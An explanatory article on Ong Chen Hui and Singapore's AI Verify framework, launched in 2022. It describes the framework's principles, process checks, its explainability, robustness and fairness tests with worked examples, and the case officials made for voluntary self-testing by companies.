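# Ong Chen Hui and the 2022 launch of AI Verify, Singapore's AI governance testing framework and toolkit

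## Ong Chen Hui and the launch of AI Verify in May 2022

AI Verify is a voluntary testing framework and software toolkit that a company can use to check its own AI system and show the results to others, such as business partners. Two Singapore government agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), developed it. Josephine Teo, then Singapore's minister for communications and information, announced it in May 2022 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. The launch documents spell the name "A.I. Verify". Ong Chen Hui, a computer scientist with a background in cybersecurity, runs the part of IMDA whose engineers built the software.

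IMDA tries to grow Singapore's digital economy and also regulates telecommunications and media, according to its *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), a press release from the week after Davos. PDPC administers the country's data protection law. Their leadership overlaps. Yeong Zee Kin, who led much of Singapore's work on AI governance in these years, was both an assistant chief executive of IMDA and PDPC's deputy commissioner, according to his biography in IMDA's *ATxAI 2023* (2023), a conference page.

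### The guidance that came first

Singapore had been advising companies on AI for about three years before it offered them a way to test their AI systems. The main document was the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework, published in 2019 and updated in a second edition in 2020. Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state, called it "a pragmatic approach" in a speech to techUK, a British technology trade body, and presented it as a reference for businesses that want to show their uses of AI are explainable, transparent and fair (Puthucheary, 2022, *Speech by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the techUK Digital Ethics Summit 2022*). A companion self-assessment guide let organisations compare their practices with the framework. Other guidance covered finance, healthcare and how employers could redesign jobs around AI.

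Yeong led the development of the Model Framework. In the November 2022 slides *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance*, Yeong described the guidance as "living documents" that would change with the technology, and as a baseline on which particular sectors could build. More than 60 companies had given input.

None of this gave companies a way to prove to outsiders that they had followed the advice. The government created AI Verify to address that problem, and the officials who launched it presented it as the next step after the Model Framework rather than as a replacement.

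### From Davos to Singapore

The main launch document is *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), a press release dated 26 May 2022 that the Ministry of Communications and Information issued jointly with IMDA and PDPC. ("World's first" is the government's own description.) The release calls the version of AI Verify that Teo announced a minimum viable product (MVP), meaning it had just enough features for early users to try it and report back. The MVP combined technical tests, which software runs on the AI model, with process checks for documents on how a company built and oversees its system. Ten companies had already tried it or commented on it, and the ministry invited others to join a pilot.

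The main text of the release quotes Teo and Chia Song Hwee, but not Ong. Teo said "we aim to help businesses become more transparent to their stakeholders", which she expected to increase public trust in AI. She asked companies from other countries to take part and to help build international standards. Chia was deputy chief executive of Temasek International, part of Singapore's state investment company, and a member of the council that advises the government on the ethical use of AI and data. He congratulated IMDA and said that companies could use the toolkit to "turn concepts of responsible and trustworthy AI into practical applications".

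Teo gave a fuller account on 1 June, when she opened ATxAI, an AI conference in Singapore that is part of the Asia Tech x Singapore event. "I launched A.I. Verify as a minimum viable product last week at Davos," said Teo (2022), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference*. She began her case for it by arguing that many AI applications are a black box even to the engineers who work on them, and that a model trained on unrepresentative data may treat some groups of people unfairly without anyone intending it. If nobody deals with such faults, she argued, people will stop trusting the technology. She said the government wanted governance to help people use AI safely and ethically, not to hold AI back. She described AI Verify as "a practical resource for voluntary self-assessment by AI system owners".

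She also hoped that wide use would lead to agreed benchmarks for how well an AI system should perform, which did not yet exist. In June 2022 a company could measure its system against the performance it had declared itself, but Singapore had no shared pass mark to offer, and Teo did not claim there was one.

On the same day, IMDA announced the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University with S$50 million in funding. It works on "trust technologies", such as methods for analysing data without exposing it and for checking how an AI system performs.

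The conference programme, Asia Tech x Singapore's *ATxAI 2022* (2022), lists Yeong, not Ong, as moderator of the panel that dealt directly with AI Verify's subject, which covered how companies show that their AI deserves trust and how anyone can validate their claims. The speakers came from Meta, the bank DBS, Standard Chartered and the recruitment software firm X0PA.AI. Ong moderated "AI in 2030", a panel on what the next decade of AI might bring and whether generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) would be among the promising advances. Her panellists included Chia and researchers from Google, Sony AI and the Singapore internet company Sea. Yeong and Ong held the same rank at IMDA, in different groups.

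No public remark by Ong from the launch itself has come to light.

The best-known defence of the approach also came from her colleagues, in January 2023, when AI Verify was still an MVP. Yeong, Lee and Tan (2023) wrote in *How Singapore is developing trustworthy AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, that "voluntary self-assessment is a start". Lee Wan Sie was then an IMDA director and Tan Wen Rui a manager for AI governance there. That June, at the next ATxAI, Teo announced the AI Verify Foundation, which develops the testing tools as open-source software. The foundation's launch page lists seven founding premier members: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company that Temasek set up.

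### Ong's career and her part in the work

Ong came to AI governance from security engineering. She studied electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, took a master's degree at Stanford, and holds a doctorate in computer science from the joint Singapore-MIT Alliance programme, according to *Dr ONG Chen Hui*, a first-person profile on the Singapore University of Technology and Design's website. Her earlier work included analysing malicious software and monitoring industrial control systems. She told Tatler Singapore, in an article available through Magzter, that at one point early in her career she was "the only woman in a lab of 29".

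Before IMDA she held a senior technical post at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, and was then chief technology officer for Asia-Pacific and Japan at Trustwave, a security company in the Singtel telecommunications group. Her work at Trustwave included consulting and research into vulnerabilities in industrial systems, cars and 5G networks. She also built minimum viable products (MVPs) there, according to the speaker biography in RSA Conference's *Ong Chen Hui*, so she already knew the form in which AI Verify first appeared.

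She was a cluster director at IMDA in 2021 and an assistant chief executive by the 2022 conference. Her group, BizTech, exists to develop industry and research in new technologies, from AI to 6G and quantum-safe communications, and is not a regulatory office. IMDA's page about the group, updated in November 2025, lists five units under her, including one for engineering.

Official biographies differ on what she did for AI Verify. In 2025 both SCAI's *Chen Hui ONG* (2025), from the Singapore Conference on AI, and Asia Tech x Singapore's *Dr Ong Chen Hui* (2025) had it that she "launched" the toolkit. In IMDA's *ATxAI* (2024) and in SICW's *Speaker*, a page for Singapore International Cyber Week, the verb is "developed". Neither word should be taken too literally. Teo made the announcement, and IMDA and PDPC as institutions developed the product. The same IMDA conference page from 2024 describes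 Thomas Tay, an assistant director in Ong's own group, as "responsible for the development of the AI Verify Toolkit". Ong's wording in her SUTD profile is more modest and probably the most accurate: she leads "engineering teams that develop technology products", and AI Verify is one of her two examples. (The other is the National Speech Corpus.)

In 2021, Ong described working on the framework. Her account does not quite fit the division of work that the job titles suggest, in which Yeong's group wrote the framework and Ong's group wrote the code.

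Ong was still assistant chief executive on 25 November 2026, according to the Singapore Government Directory's *BizTech Group* page. She chaired the AI Verify Foundation's governing committee in May 2024, and SICW still listed her as the Foundation's chair in 2025, but it is unclear whether she held that post in late 2026. Lee Wan Sie, who co-wrote the World Economic Forum article, was by then the Foundation's executive director, according to the staff note in AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That is a separate post, so it does not show whether Ong was still chair.

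### What Ong has said about testing AI

Her fullest statement on the subject predates the launch. In *Dr Ong Chen Hui, Cluster Director, Biztech Group*, Liew (2021) interviewed her for a special report on women in government technology, published by GovInsider, which covers that field. Asked for her most impactful project of the year, Ong said one was examining how to take the Model AI Governance Framework and "crystallise it into a Testing Framework", so that companies could be more open about their AI systems "through objective assessments". She said the tests would measure the principles in the Model Framework and give consumers and others "verifiable proof that the AI functions as claimed". Her team was already building a minimum viable product, and she thought it important to stress-test the tools to make sure companies would find them easy to use.

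What she described is recognisably AI Verify, though she did not use the name. "Objective" and "verifiable" became the two main adjectives of the launch, and the last two words of her phrase, "as claimed", describe the central design choice, which was to have the test check a claim made by the company. She was more ambitious than the eventual product in wanting proof for consumers. The 2022 toolkit's reports were for "developers, management, and business partners", in the ministry's words. Yeong and colleagues conceded in 2023 that different audiences, including consumers, need different information, and that someone would still have to develop report templates for them.

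In the same interview Ong brought up GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI had released in 2020. She said its abilities sounded exciting "at face value", but she wanted to "move past the hype" and look at what such models could really do, what problems came with them, and where Singapore companies might use them. The interview took place about a year before ChatGPT was released. Her remarks made her a natural choice to moderate the 2022 panel that asked about generative AI, though they did not cover how she thought such a system should be tested.

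There is little public record of her views from the next two years. IMDA listed her on the generative AI panel at ATxAI on 7 June 2023, where the speakers discussed how to evaluate models. AI Verify Foundation's *Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence (ATxAI) 2023* (2023) reports points from several of them, including a call from Michael Zeller of Temasek for independent third-party evaluation, but none from Ong. She next spoke to the press in December 2023, about language models for Southeast Asia. Her comment in *SEA LLM*, a press release from Singapore's science agency, A*STAR, concerns talent and industry collaboration, not testing.

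Ong's clearest quotation on testing dates from 29 May 2024, when she and Peter Mattson, president of MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks, signed a memorandum of intent to develop common safety tests for generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation's page *Collaboration with MLCommons* gives the date and the signatories. In the MLCommons press release, Ong spoke of "first moves towards globally accepted AI safety benchmarks and testing standards". She said the Foundation wanted to help its partners "build trust in their models and applications" across the cultures and languages in which they had developed them, and she invited more partners to join. The statement is press-release language with little argument, but it shows that two years after Teo had hoped for shared benchmarks, Ong was still describing the first moves towards them, now for generative AI, which the 2022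 launch had not been about.

Two days later, on 31 May, she moderated the last panel at ATxAI 2024, on the science behind responsible AI. An audience member asked how anyone could enforce voluntary benchmarks and restrictions, and whether they would deter bad actors. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US AI Safety Institute, replied that her institute's guidance was not legally binding but that industry had largely complied with it. According to the summary in AI Verify Foundation's *Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence (ATxAI) 2024* (2024), Ong closed the session by stressing that AI governance goes beyond legislation, and that voluntary commitment is just as important and effectively drives innovation in AI safety.

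That is a paraphrase by the staff of a foundation she chaired, not her own wording. It is still the closest thing to a public defence by Ong of the voluntary principle behind AI Verify. She was speaking about AI governance in general and named innovation as the benefit. The questioner had asked about bad actors, but the summary includes no answer from her on that point.

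## How AI Verify checks an AI system

For the 2022 pilot, IMDA and PDPC wrote a testing framework that set out what a company should check. The toolkit combined the results of the technical tests and process checks in one report. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, published the fullest public description of that version in its article *AI Verify*, nearly a year after the launch.

### The eleven principles

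The framework has eleven principles in five groups. IMDA and PDPC aligned them with international guidelines, including those of the EU and the OECD. The pilot covered eight of these principles. All eight had process checks, and three also had technical tests.

| Group | Principle | Process checks in 2022 | Technical test in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency about the use of AI | Transparency | Yes | No |
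| How the model reaches a decision | Explainability | Yes | Yes |
| | Repeatability and reproducibility | Yes | No |
| Safety and resilience | Safety | Yes | No |
| | Security | Not in the pilot | Not in the pilot |
| | Robustness | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | Fairness | Yes | Yes |
| | Data governance | Not in the pilot | Not in the pilot |
| Management and oversight | Accountability | Yes | No |
| | Human agency and oversight | Yes | No |
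| | Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | Not in the pilot | Not in the pilot |

An annex to the launch press release, MDDI's *Background on Singapore's AI Governance Work*, explains why the agencies chose these eight principles. (MDDI is the ministry's current name.) They wanted at least one principle from each group, and only principles that open-source tools or established methods could already test. They left out cybersecurity and data governance to avoid duplicating existing testing and certification schemes, a reason Yeong and colleagues also gave in 2023. The annex doesn't separately explain why inclusive growth was left out, but the most likely reason is that there was no established test for it. By June 2023 all three missing principles had joined the framework, inclusive growth with a single process check.

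The list of principles had already changed once before the launch. PDPC's *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework*, a short paper from July 2021, listed twelve principles in four groups. PDPC counted repeatability and reproducibility separately and put transparency under management and oversight. By May 2022, transparency had its own group.

### From a principle to a test

The principle of explainability is too vague to test directly, so PDPC's 2021 paper gave each principle a definition, testable criteria, a testing process, metrics and, where they exist, thresholds. The 2022 version kept that structure, and the Future of Privacy Forum used explainability to illustrate it.

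AI Verify defined explainability as the "ability to assess the factors that led to (an) AI system's decision", as well as its overall behaviour, outcomes and implications. Two testable criteria followed from this definition. Developers could run explainability methods that help users understand what drives the model's output, and could show that they preferred inherently interpretable models.

Each criterion then had a testing process, or set of steps to carry out. For the first criterion, the developer ran software to calculate how much each input feature (a piece of information such as income or age) contributed to the output. For the second, the developer documented the reasons for choosing the model, along with the risks and trade-offs. The metric was the result of these steps, either a set of feature contributions or a written evaluation.

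The last step would have been a threshold, the value at which a result becomes acceptable, but the MVP did not supply any. PDPC had said in 2021 that AI technologies were "still nascent and rapidly evolving", so industry and regulators often had not set thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum added that uses of AI and methods of testing it were also changing quickly. A single threshold for all uses would also have been hard to defend, since an error rate that is acceptable in film recommendations would be alarming in medical diagnosis.

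Each company set its own benchmarks until shared ones existed. The current framework, which the AI Verify Foundation updated in May 2025, no longer includes thresholds. The Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists four elements, which are principles, outcomes, processes and evidence.

### What a process check records

In a process check, the company states whether a particular document exists. In the 2022 version, process checks for safety covered evidence that the company had assessed the system's risks, dealt with known risks and decided how much remaining risk was acceptable. Those for reproducibility covered records of where the model and its data came from. These examples come from *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website that invited companies to join the pilot.

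AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (June 2023) shows a finished checklist in a 71-page mock report on a credit-risk model at the fictional "ABC Company". It reflects a slightly later version than the 2022 launch, with all eleven principles and 85 process checks. Each entry lists a step the company should take, the evidence that would show it was taken, and the type of document that counts as evidence. The company marks the entry "Yes", "No" or "Not Applicable" and can add an explanation.

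One entry under accountability, for instance, concerns independent oversight. The recommended step is to have a model reviewed by people other than those who train and deploy it. The evidence is documentation, such as a log, register or database, of a strategy for keeping oversight independent. A "Yes" therefore means that ABC Company has this documentation, but does not measure how independent the reviewers are in practice.

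A few entries are more demanding. To check repeatability, the company runs the model several times on the same input and compares the outputs. The framework suggests a statistical limit for the differences (1.96 standard deviations, if they are normally distributed). Even this check ultimately depends on whether the company has documentary evidence that it did this.

ABC Company answered "Yes" to 32 checks, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24. In the report, the "No" answers come with a warning that there may be a risk the company needs to assess or reduce, and with recommended next steps, but they do not make the company fail. The number of checks varies widely between principles. Repeatability and reproducibility have 15 and explainability has one, although explainability also has a technical test.

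### Explainability: dividing up a prediction

IMDA packaged other organisations' open-source libraries for the technical tests. The Future of Privacy Forum names four: SHAP for explainability, the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit for robustness, and AIF360 and Fairlearn for fairness.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP as a way to divide the credit for a single prediction among the model's features. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The credit for feature *i* is

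$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the full set of features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's output given only the features in *S*. The bracket is the change in the output when feature *i* is added to the group. The fraction is a weight that averages that change over every order in which the features could be added.

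Take an invented model that estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, using only income and age. Its output is 0.30 with neither feature, 0.50 with income only, 0.40 with age only and 0.70 with both. If income arrives first, it raises the output from 0.30 to 0.50, which is 0.20. If it arrives second, it raises the output from 0.40 to 0.70, which is 0.30. With two features the weights are both one half, so:

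- income: ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.25
- age: ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.15

The two credits add up to 0.40, the difference between 0.30 and 0.70. Income alone adds 0.20 and age alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.10 appears only when the model has both, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up credits, only this rule has all three of these properties: the credits add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

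Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP uses the average prediction given the known features. In the example, 0.30 is the average prediction before anything is known about the applicant. A common shortcut for calculating these averages treats the features as independent, which can change the credits when features are related, as income and age usually are. Each added feature also takes more computing. Eight features give 256 possible groups, but thirty give more than a billion, so in practice the software estimates the values.

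SHAP explains one prediction at a time. The sample report combines the size of the credits across all predictions into a bar chart of the features that matter most to the model. Because the chart uses absolute values, it shows how much a feature matters but not whether it helps or hurts an applicant. Gender and race are among the eight features of ABC Company's mock credit model. The advice beside the chart covers whether to share the list with stakeholders, or to group the features into broader categories if the details are confidential, but does not address whether a lender should use race at all.

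The sample report also describes the test as determining whether explanations "can be generated for a given model". This requirement is easy to meet, since one of Lundberg and Lee's methods works on any model.

### Robustness: disturbing the inputs

A robust model keeps working when its inputs are unusual or someone has tampered with them. The Adversarial Robustness Toolkit (its developers call it Toolbox) is a Python library for studying attacks on machine learning. LF AI (2020), a Linux Foundation body that hosts open-source AI projects, listed four kinds of attack that the library covers: evasion (altering an input so the model gets it wrong), poisoning (corrupting the training data), extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (working out private facts about the training data). AI Verify's robustness test resembles evasion. The software alters the test data, runs the model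 again and compares its accuracy before and after.

The 2023 sample report used a method called Boundary Attack, which adds enough random noise to a record to make the model misclassify it, then removes as much noise as it can while keeping the answer wrong. On 2,500 records, the mock model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26%, and the report concluded that the model "may not be robust".

The example in the report is a reason for some caution about that result. The original record is for an 86-year-old with an income of 64,570 and a gender code of 1. In the altered version, the age is 0 and the gender code is about 233,601. No real applicant would have these values, and a simple check on the input form would catch them. The Foundation warns in the same report that the algorithm was meant for images and is "not well-tested" on tables of data, the main kind of data the toolkit could handle.

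### Fairness: choosing what to measure

AIF360 and Fairlearn measure how a model treats different groups of people and include methods for reducing the unfairness they find. Microsoft's *Fairlearn whitepaper* (2020) distinguishes allocation harms, such as a system withholding loans or jobs from a group, from quality-of-service harms, where a system works less well for one group than another.

AI Verify's fairness test compares a model's outputs with the "ground truth", meaning the correct answers, for groups that the company specifies. A company can compare them in many ways, and the answers can conflict. Suppose a lender has two groups of applicants:

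- Group A has 400 applicants, of whom 200 are qualified. The model approves 160 qualified and 20 unqualified applicants.
- Group B has 200 applicants, of whom 100 are qualified. The model approves 60 qualified and 30 unqualified applicants.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants approved | 180/400 = 45% | 90/200 = 45% | None |
| Share of qualified applicants approved (true positive rate) | 160/200 = 80% | 60/100 = 60% | 20 points |
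| Share of unqualified applicants approved (false positive rate) | 20/200 = 10% | 30/100 = 30% | 20 points |
| Share of approved applicants who are qualified (positive predictive value) | 160/180 = 89% | 60/90 = 67% | 22 points |

The lender treats the groups identically by the first measure, but the second shows that a qualified person in group B is much less likely to get a loan than a qualified person in group A. The overall approval rates match because group B's extra approvals among unqualified applicants exactly offset its shortfall among qualified ones.

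Even a well-known threshold can give different results depending on which applicants are compared. US employment regulators use an "80% rule", under which the selection rate for a minority group should be at least 80% of the rate for the majority. The lender passes when all applicants are counted, because the ratio of approval rates is 100%, but fails when only qualified applicants are counted, because the ratio is 60 to 80, or 75%.

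The company chooses the metric, and the toolkit helps with a questionnaire called the fairness tree. In its later documentation, AI Verify Foundation explains that there are more than 20 fairness metrics, that no system can satisfy all of them together, and that it chose ten common ones. It adapted the tree from Aequitas, an existing tool for auditing bias. The user answers three questions:

1. Does fairness here mean equal representation, avoiding wrong predictions, or making correct ones?
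2. Which outcome matters most, for example qualified people receiving the opportunity or unqualified people receiving it?
3. Does the final decision depend heavily on the model?

The documentation gives the example of a company that screens job applicants. The company cares most about correct predictions and about qualified people getting the job, and a human takes part in the final decision. Given these answers, the tree selects the true positive rate. A lender that gave the same answers would find the 20-point gap, which it would miss if it compared only overall approval rates.

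The company has to keep some record of this choice. The later toolkit prompts users to document the reasons for their answers, and one of the fairness process checks is whether the company has a strategy for selecting metrics. The sample report also includes the full set of metrics in an annex, so a business partner who received the whole document could spot a gap that the chosen metric did not show.

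Such a reader would need to be careful with the definitions. The Foundation's documentation defines the false negative rate as errors among people who are actually negative, which is normally the definition of the false *positive* rate, so the two appear to be swapped. It also defines "equal selection parity" as a difference in the number of approvals. Taken literally, that would give a gap of 90 in the example above because group A is twice as large.

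### Running the software and reading the report

The toolkit ran on the company's own computers, so neither the model nor the data had to leave the building. This was one of the agencies' reasons for having companies test themselves. *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)* (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2024) describes the toolkit as a set of testing tools in a Docker container, a package that bundles software with everything it needs to run. The company loaded its model through a web interface, supplied test data and correct answers, and followed the instructions on screen. Among the ten companies involved before the launch, Singapore Airlines contributed expertise, and the IT services company NCS tried an alpha version on a transport project in April 2022, according to IMDA's *Quotes from Industry and Partners*.

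The software tests a model from the outside. *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the AI Verify Foundation's guide to a later version, describes this as "black-box testing", in which the toolkit feeds data to a finished model and examines the output without analysing the model's internal workings.

At the end, the toolkit produced a summary report with the test results, help in interpreting them and the completed checklist. The 2023 sample has no overall score or grade. Its summary page shows "3 / 3" beside "tests successfully run", which means only that the three technical tests finished running, though a reader could mistake it for a pass mark. One of the three was the robustness test, in which the model lost almost half its accuracy. The Foundation states that only an unmodified report counts as an AI Verify report.

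The 2022 toolkit accepted binary classification models, which choose between two answers such as "approve" and "reject", and regression models, which predict a number such as a house price. The models had to be built with common software such as scikit-learn, TensorFlow or XGBoost. According to the launch annex, the size limit was about two gigabytes, and larger models and systems that chain several components together might not work. Support for images was limited, the robustness test did not yet work on regression models, and the toolkit could not accept unsupervised models, which look for patterns in data without being given correct answers.

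By June 2023, AI Verify could also test models that classify inputs into more than two categories, according to *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, a short primer from the AI Verify Foundation's launch. The primer states that AI Verify "cannot test generative AI". The Foundation later offered separate tools for that.

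## The case for letting companies test themselves

Under AI Verify, a company controls its own test, from choosing the fairness metric to deciding who sees the report. IMDA and PDPC chose this design and explained why most fully in the pilot invitation, *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*.

### What the agencies wanted

The article lists three objectives, starting with trust between a business and the people it deals with. In slides for an international standards committee in late 2023, Lee Wan Sie of IMDA named customers, partners, shareholders, regulators and consumers as the people a company might want to convince.

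AI Verify was also meant to make it easier for companies to work under several countries' AI rules. Most countries endorse similar principles but interpret them differently, so a company that sells in many markets may face a different framework in each. IMDA therefore mapped AI Verify onto other frameworks. By late 2023 it had a "crosswalk" to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, showing which checks in one framework correspond to which in the other. The crosswalk doesn't oblige an American regulator or customer to accept a Singapore report.

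This mattered a great deal to Singapore because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a small country is likely to have to live with AI rules that larger powers write. From early 2020 the European Commission was planning an AI law that could also bind companies outside Europe, and this influenced Singapore's thinking.

The agencies also wanted to supply material for international standards. Singapore is a member of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of two global standards bodies. IMDA hoped to collect practices and benchmarks from companies that used AI Verify and pass them on. Lee later suggested the framework's 80-odd process checks as possible input to the committee's work.

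The Future of Privacy Forum counts as a fourth aim a local community of testers that would include developers, companies that own AI systems, advisers, technology suppliers and researchers. IMDA planned roundtables where companies could discuss policy with regulators at an early stage, and workshops where each industry would try to agree on benchmarks. In the same article, the makers also called for independent testing firms, and for certification bodies to approve those firms' reports. Four years later, Singapore announced a scheme to accredit outside testers, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The strongest version of the case therefore treats self-testing as a first stage, and it would be unfair to judge the 2022 design as if its makers had thought self-testing was enough.

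### The argument in four steps

The makers' argument is spread over several documents. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Nobody can check a company against a principle alone, so someone has to turn the principle into tests.
2. If companies use the same tests, outsiders can compare their claims.
3. If companies run the tests themselves, their models and data stay in-house.
4. If use is voluntary, the science of testing can mature before the law fixes its methods.

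The agencies came close to stating the need for tests. In 2021 PDPC wrote that the framework would "translate AI ethical principles into tangible results". The pilot invitation says that "voluntary self-assessment is a start", a line Yeong and colleagues also used in 2023. In the invitation, the line comes between a list of Singapore's earlier guidance and the demand that companies make verifiable claims. In that context, it reads as a comment on the older checklists, with AI Verify as the improvement on them. The agencies did not say outright that a principle can't be checked without a test, but that is a safe inference.

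The argument that self-testing makes results comparable is weaker. The Ministry of Communications and Information wrote only that self-testing would provide "a common basis to declare results". Two lenders could run the same software, choose different fairness metrics, and produce reports that nobody could rank. The shared benchmarks that Teo hoped for were meant to help with this, so the argument depends on many companies using the toolkit, because a handful can't supply benchmarks for a whole industry.

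The makers made the confidentiality argument explicitly, and it is a good one. A bank's credit model may be a trade secret, and the data behind it may contain customers' records, so a bank might well refuse any test that required handing them over. But this is a stronger argument for running the software on the bank's own computers than for having the bank's own staff run it. An outside tester could use the same toolkit on the premises, and by late 2023 Lee was listing third-party testing as one of its uses.

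The launch documents contain only part of the argument about timing. The ministry called AI testing "an emergent space", and Teo wanted a "balanced approach towards regulations", but neither said that rules should wait for better tests. Officials made that argument in 2023. Lee told the standards committee that it was "premature to impose hard regulations" on such a young field. In an interview for CNBC's *Singapore is not looking to regulate A.I. just yet* (2023), she gave a more practical reason: "if I want to enforce [regulation], I must know how to do it."

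IMDA made the same point about generative AI in its June 2023 press release, which Microsoft reposted as *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*. It argued that technical tools and standards have to be ready before regulation can be effective, and that most of them were still in development. The Ministry of Communications and Information gave parliament a separate reason that year in *Feasibility of Establishing Body to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. It said that AI has too many uses for a "one-size-fits-all approach" to work, and that nobody could anticipate every risk.

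None of these officials ruled out regulation. Lee told CNBC that it might come later, and that AI Verify might then help companies show that they complied. On this view, the government could use the pilot to find out which tests work before anyone faced a penalty for failing one. Although the officials didn't say so, the lack of a pass mark also helps, because a company that expected a public "fail" would have little reason to volunteer.

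### The ten companies at the launch

The May 2022 press release names ten companies that had "already tested and/or provided feedback". IMDA published their statements in an annex, along with one from the Land Transport Authority, the government agency that worked with NCS. These statements are endorsements that the government chose to publish, not independent reviews.

| Company | What its executive said |
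|---|---|
| AWS | It was happy to have contributed, and the toolkit would help developers adopt best practices |
| DBS Bank | IMDA had moved beyond high-level principles, and DBS had helped develop and test some of its approaches over the years |
| Google | It appreciated Singapore's "open and consultative approach" |
| Meta | The toolkit was a "positive development" for building ethical principles into products |
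| Microsoft | It applauded the government's leadership and said such tools help organisations build robust testing |
| Singapore Airlines | It had contributed expertise in data science and AI, and had gained insights for its own digital work |
| NCS, with the Land Transport Authority | NCS had tested an early version on a transport project; the Authority, still new to AI, wanted clear guidelines |
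| Standard Chartered | The framework would improve accountability and encourage more organisations to use AI responsibly |
| UCARE.AI | The framework gave companies a foundation for testing their AI systems |
| X0PA.AI | The toolkit was easy to use, and the work gave X0PA access to what other companies had learnt |

No executive in IMDA's annex reports a test result, a fault in an AI system or a complaint about the toolkit. NCS is the only company that describes a completed test on a particular project. Later accounts show that Singapore Airlines and X0PA also tried AI Verify on their own systems. The other seven may only have commented.

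Some of the praise should also count for less. Google had contributed to the advisory council that guided AI Verify's development. Microsoft's statement reappeared almost word for word a year later in IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, so the second version is not evidence about a year's experience with the toolkit. Still, the support has some value because AWS, Google and Microsoft compete with one another, yet all publicly backed one government's tests. AI Verify needed that kind of support because it hoped to contribute to international standards.

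Sarah Cameron, a technology lawyer, pointed out in Pinsent Masons' *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit* that in 2022 nobody could assess the whole toolkit without joining the pilot. She added that some pilot users had spoken well of it on a conference panel.

### Singapore Airlines and its chatbot

The airline's case is the most detailed account of what an early user had to do. It comes from AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success*, a promotional page, so its open discussion of the difficulties is more useful.

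Singapore Airlines tried AI Verify on Joey, a chatbot it had built in-house and launched in April 2021 to answer employees' questions about human resources. Joey's language model searched the airline's HR documents and lists of common questions, then ranked the results to find an answer. The airline joined the beta test before the May 2022 launch, hoping to make its AI fairer and more transparent, protect personal data, and keep its customers' confidence.

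The preparation took "a substantial amount of time". Staff had to learn how AI Verify organised its principles and criteria, and work out how these applied to technical tests and process checks. They also had to set up a suitable computing environment and document everything they found.

Then they found that the toolkit did not support Joey's type of model, which was a bigger problem. The airline went ahead with the testing framework and the process checks "where possible". The account describes no technical test of Joey, so the best-documented early use of AI Verify was largely a review of documents and procedures.

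That review led the airline to introduce tests of the relevant principles at different stages of development. It also led the airline to improve its model card (a short document that describes a model) and add a visual aid to quantify how well a model could be explained. The airline continued to teach staff about responsible AI. It considered the toolkit "a great starting point" for self-assessment and thought such work would help develop standards and benchmarks.

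These benefits are plausible and fit the makers' theory that a company learns by testing itself, but they are all changes to how the airline works. The account gives no figures for Joey's accuracy or fairness before and after, and mentions no harmful answer that the process caught. Joey also served employees, so it was a poor test of whether AI Verify could strengthen customers' confidence.

X0PA's test went more smoothly because the toolkit could handle its model. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Minimising Biases in Hiring*, X0PA used a gradient boosting model, which combines many simple decision trees, to predict which candidates its clients would shortlist. It spent about two weeks learning what the toolkit needed, then built a data pipeline to check for bias at any time. The fairness metrics helped it see where bias might arise and choose which features to use in training. X0PA kept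 using the toolkit after the pilot. X0PA's case is better evidence for the technical tests than the airline's, because the model affects people's livelihoods and the results informed how X0PA built it. But X0PA sells this software to employers, so it has an interest in saying that it is fair, and the account doesn't give the size of any bias X0PA found or removed.

### Take-up by June 2023

By June 2023 the pilot had attracted "the interest of" more than 50 local and multinational companies, including IBM, Dell, Hitachi and UBS, according to the release that Microsoft reposted. IMDA did not say how many of them had tested a system or shown anyone a report. The new AI Verify Foundation had more than 100 members by November 2023, but a company can join without testing anything.

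UBS and IBM described their experience on stage when Teo launched the Foundation. Mah (2023), in *Singapore Doubles Down on Responsible AI*, quoted Helen Wang, who validates AI models at UBS, as saying the toolkit produced a technical report "at the click of a button", with explanations, definitions and illustrations. Someone in Wang's job knows what a useful validation report looks like, so her approval counts for more than a chief executive's general endorsement. But her quoted remarks don't identify the model or its results, and UBS isn't in the Foundation's collection of user accounts, *AI Verify users*, which includes Dell, IBM, Singapore Airlines and X0PA.

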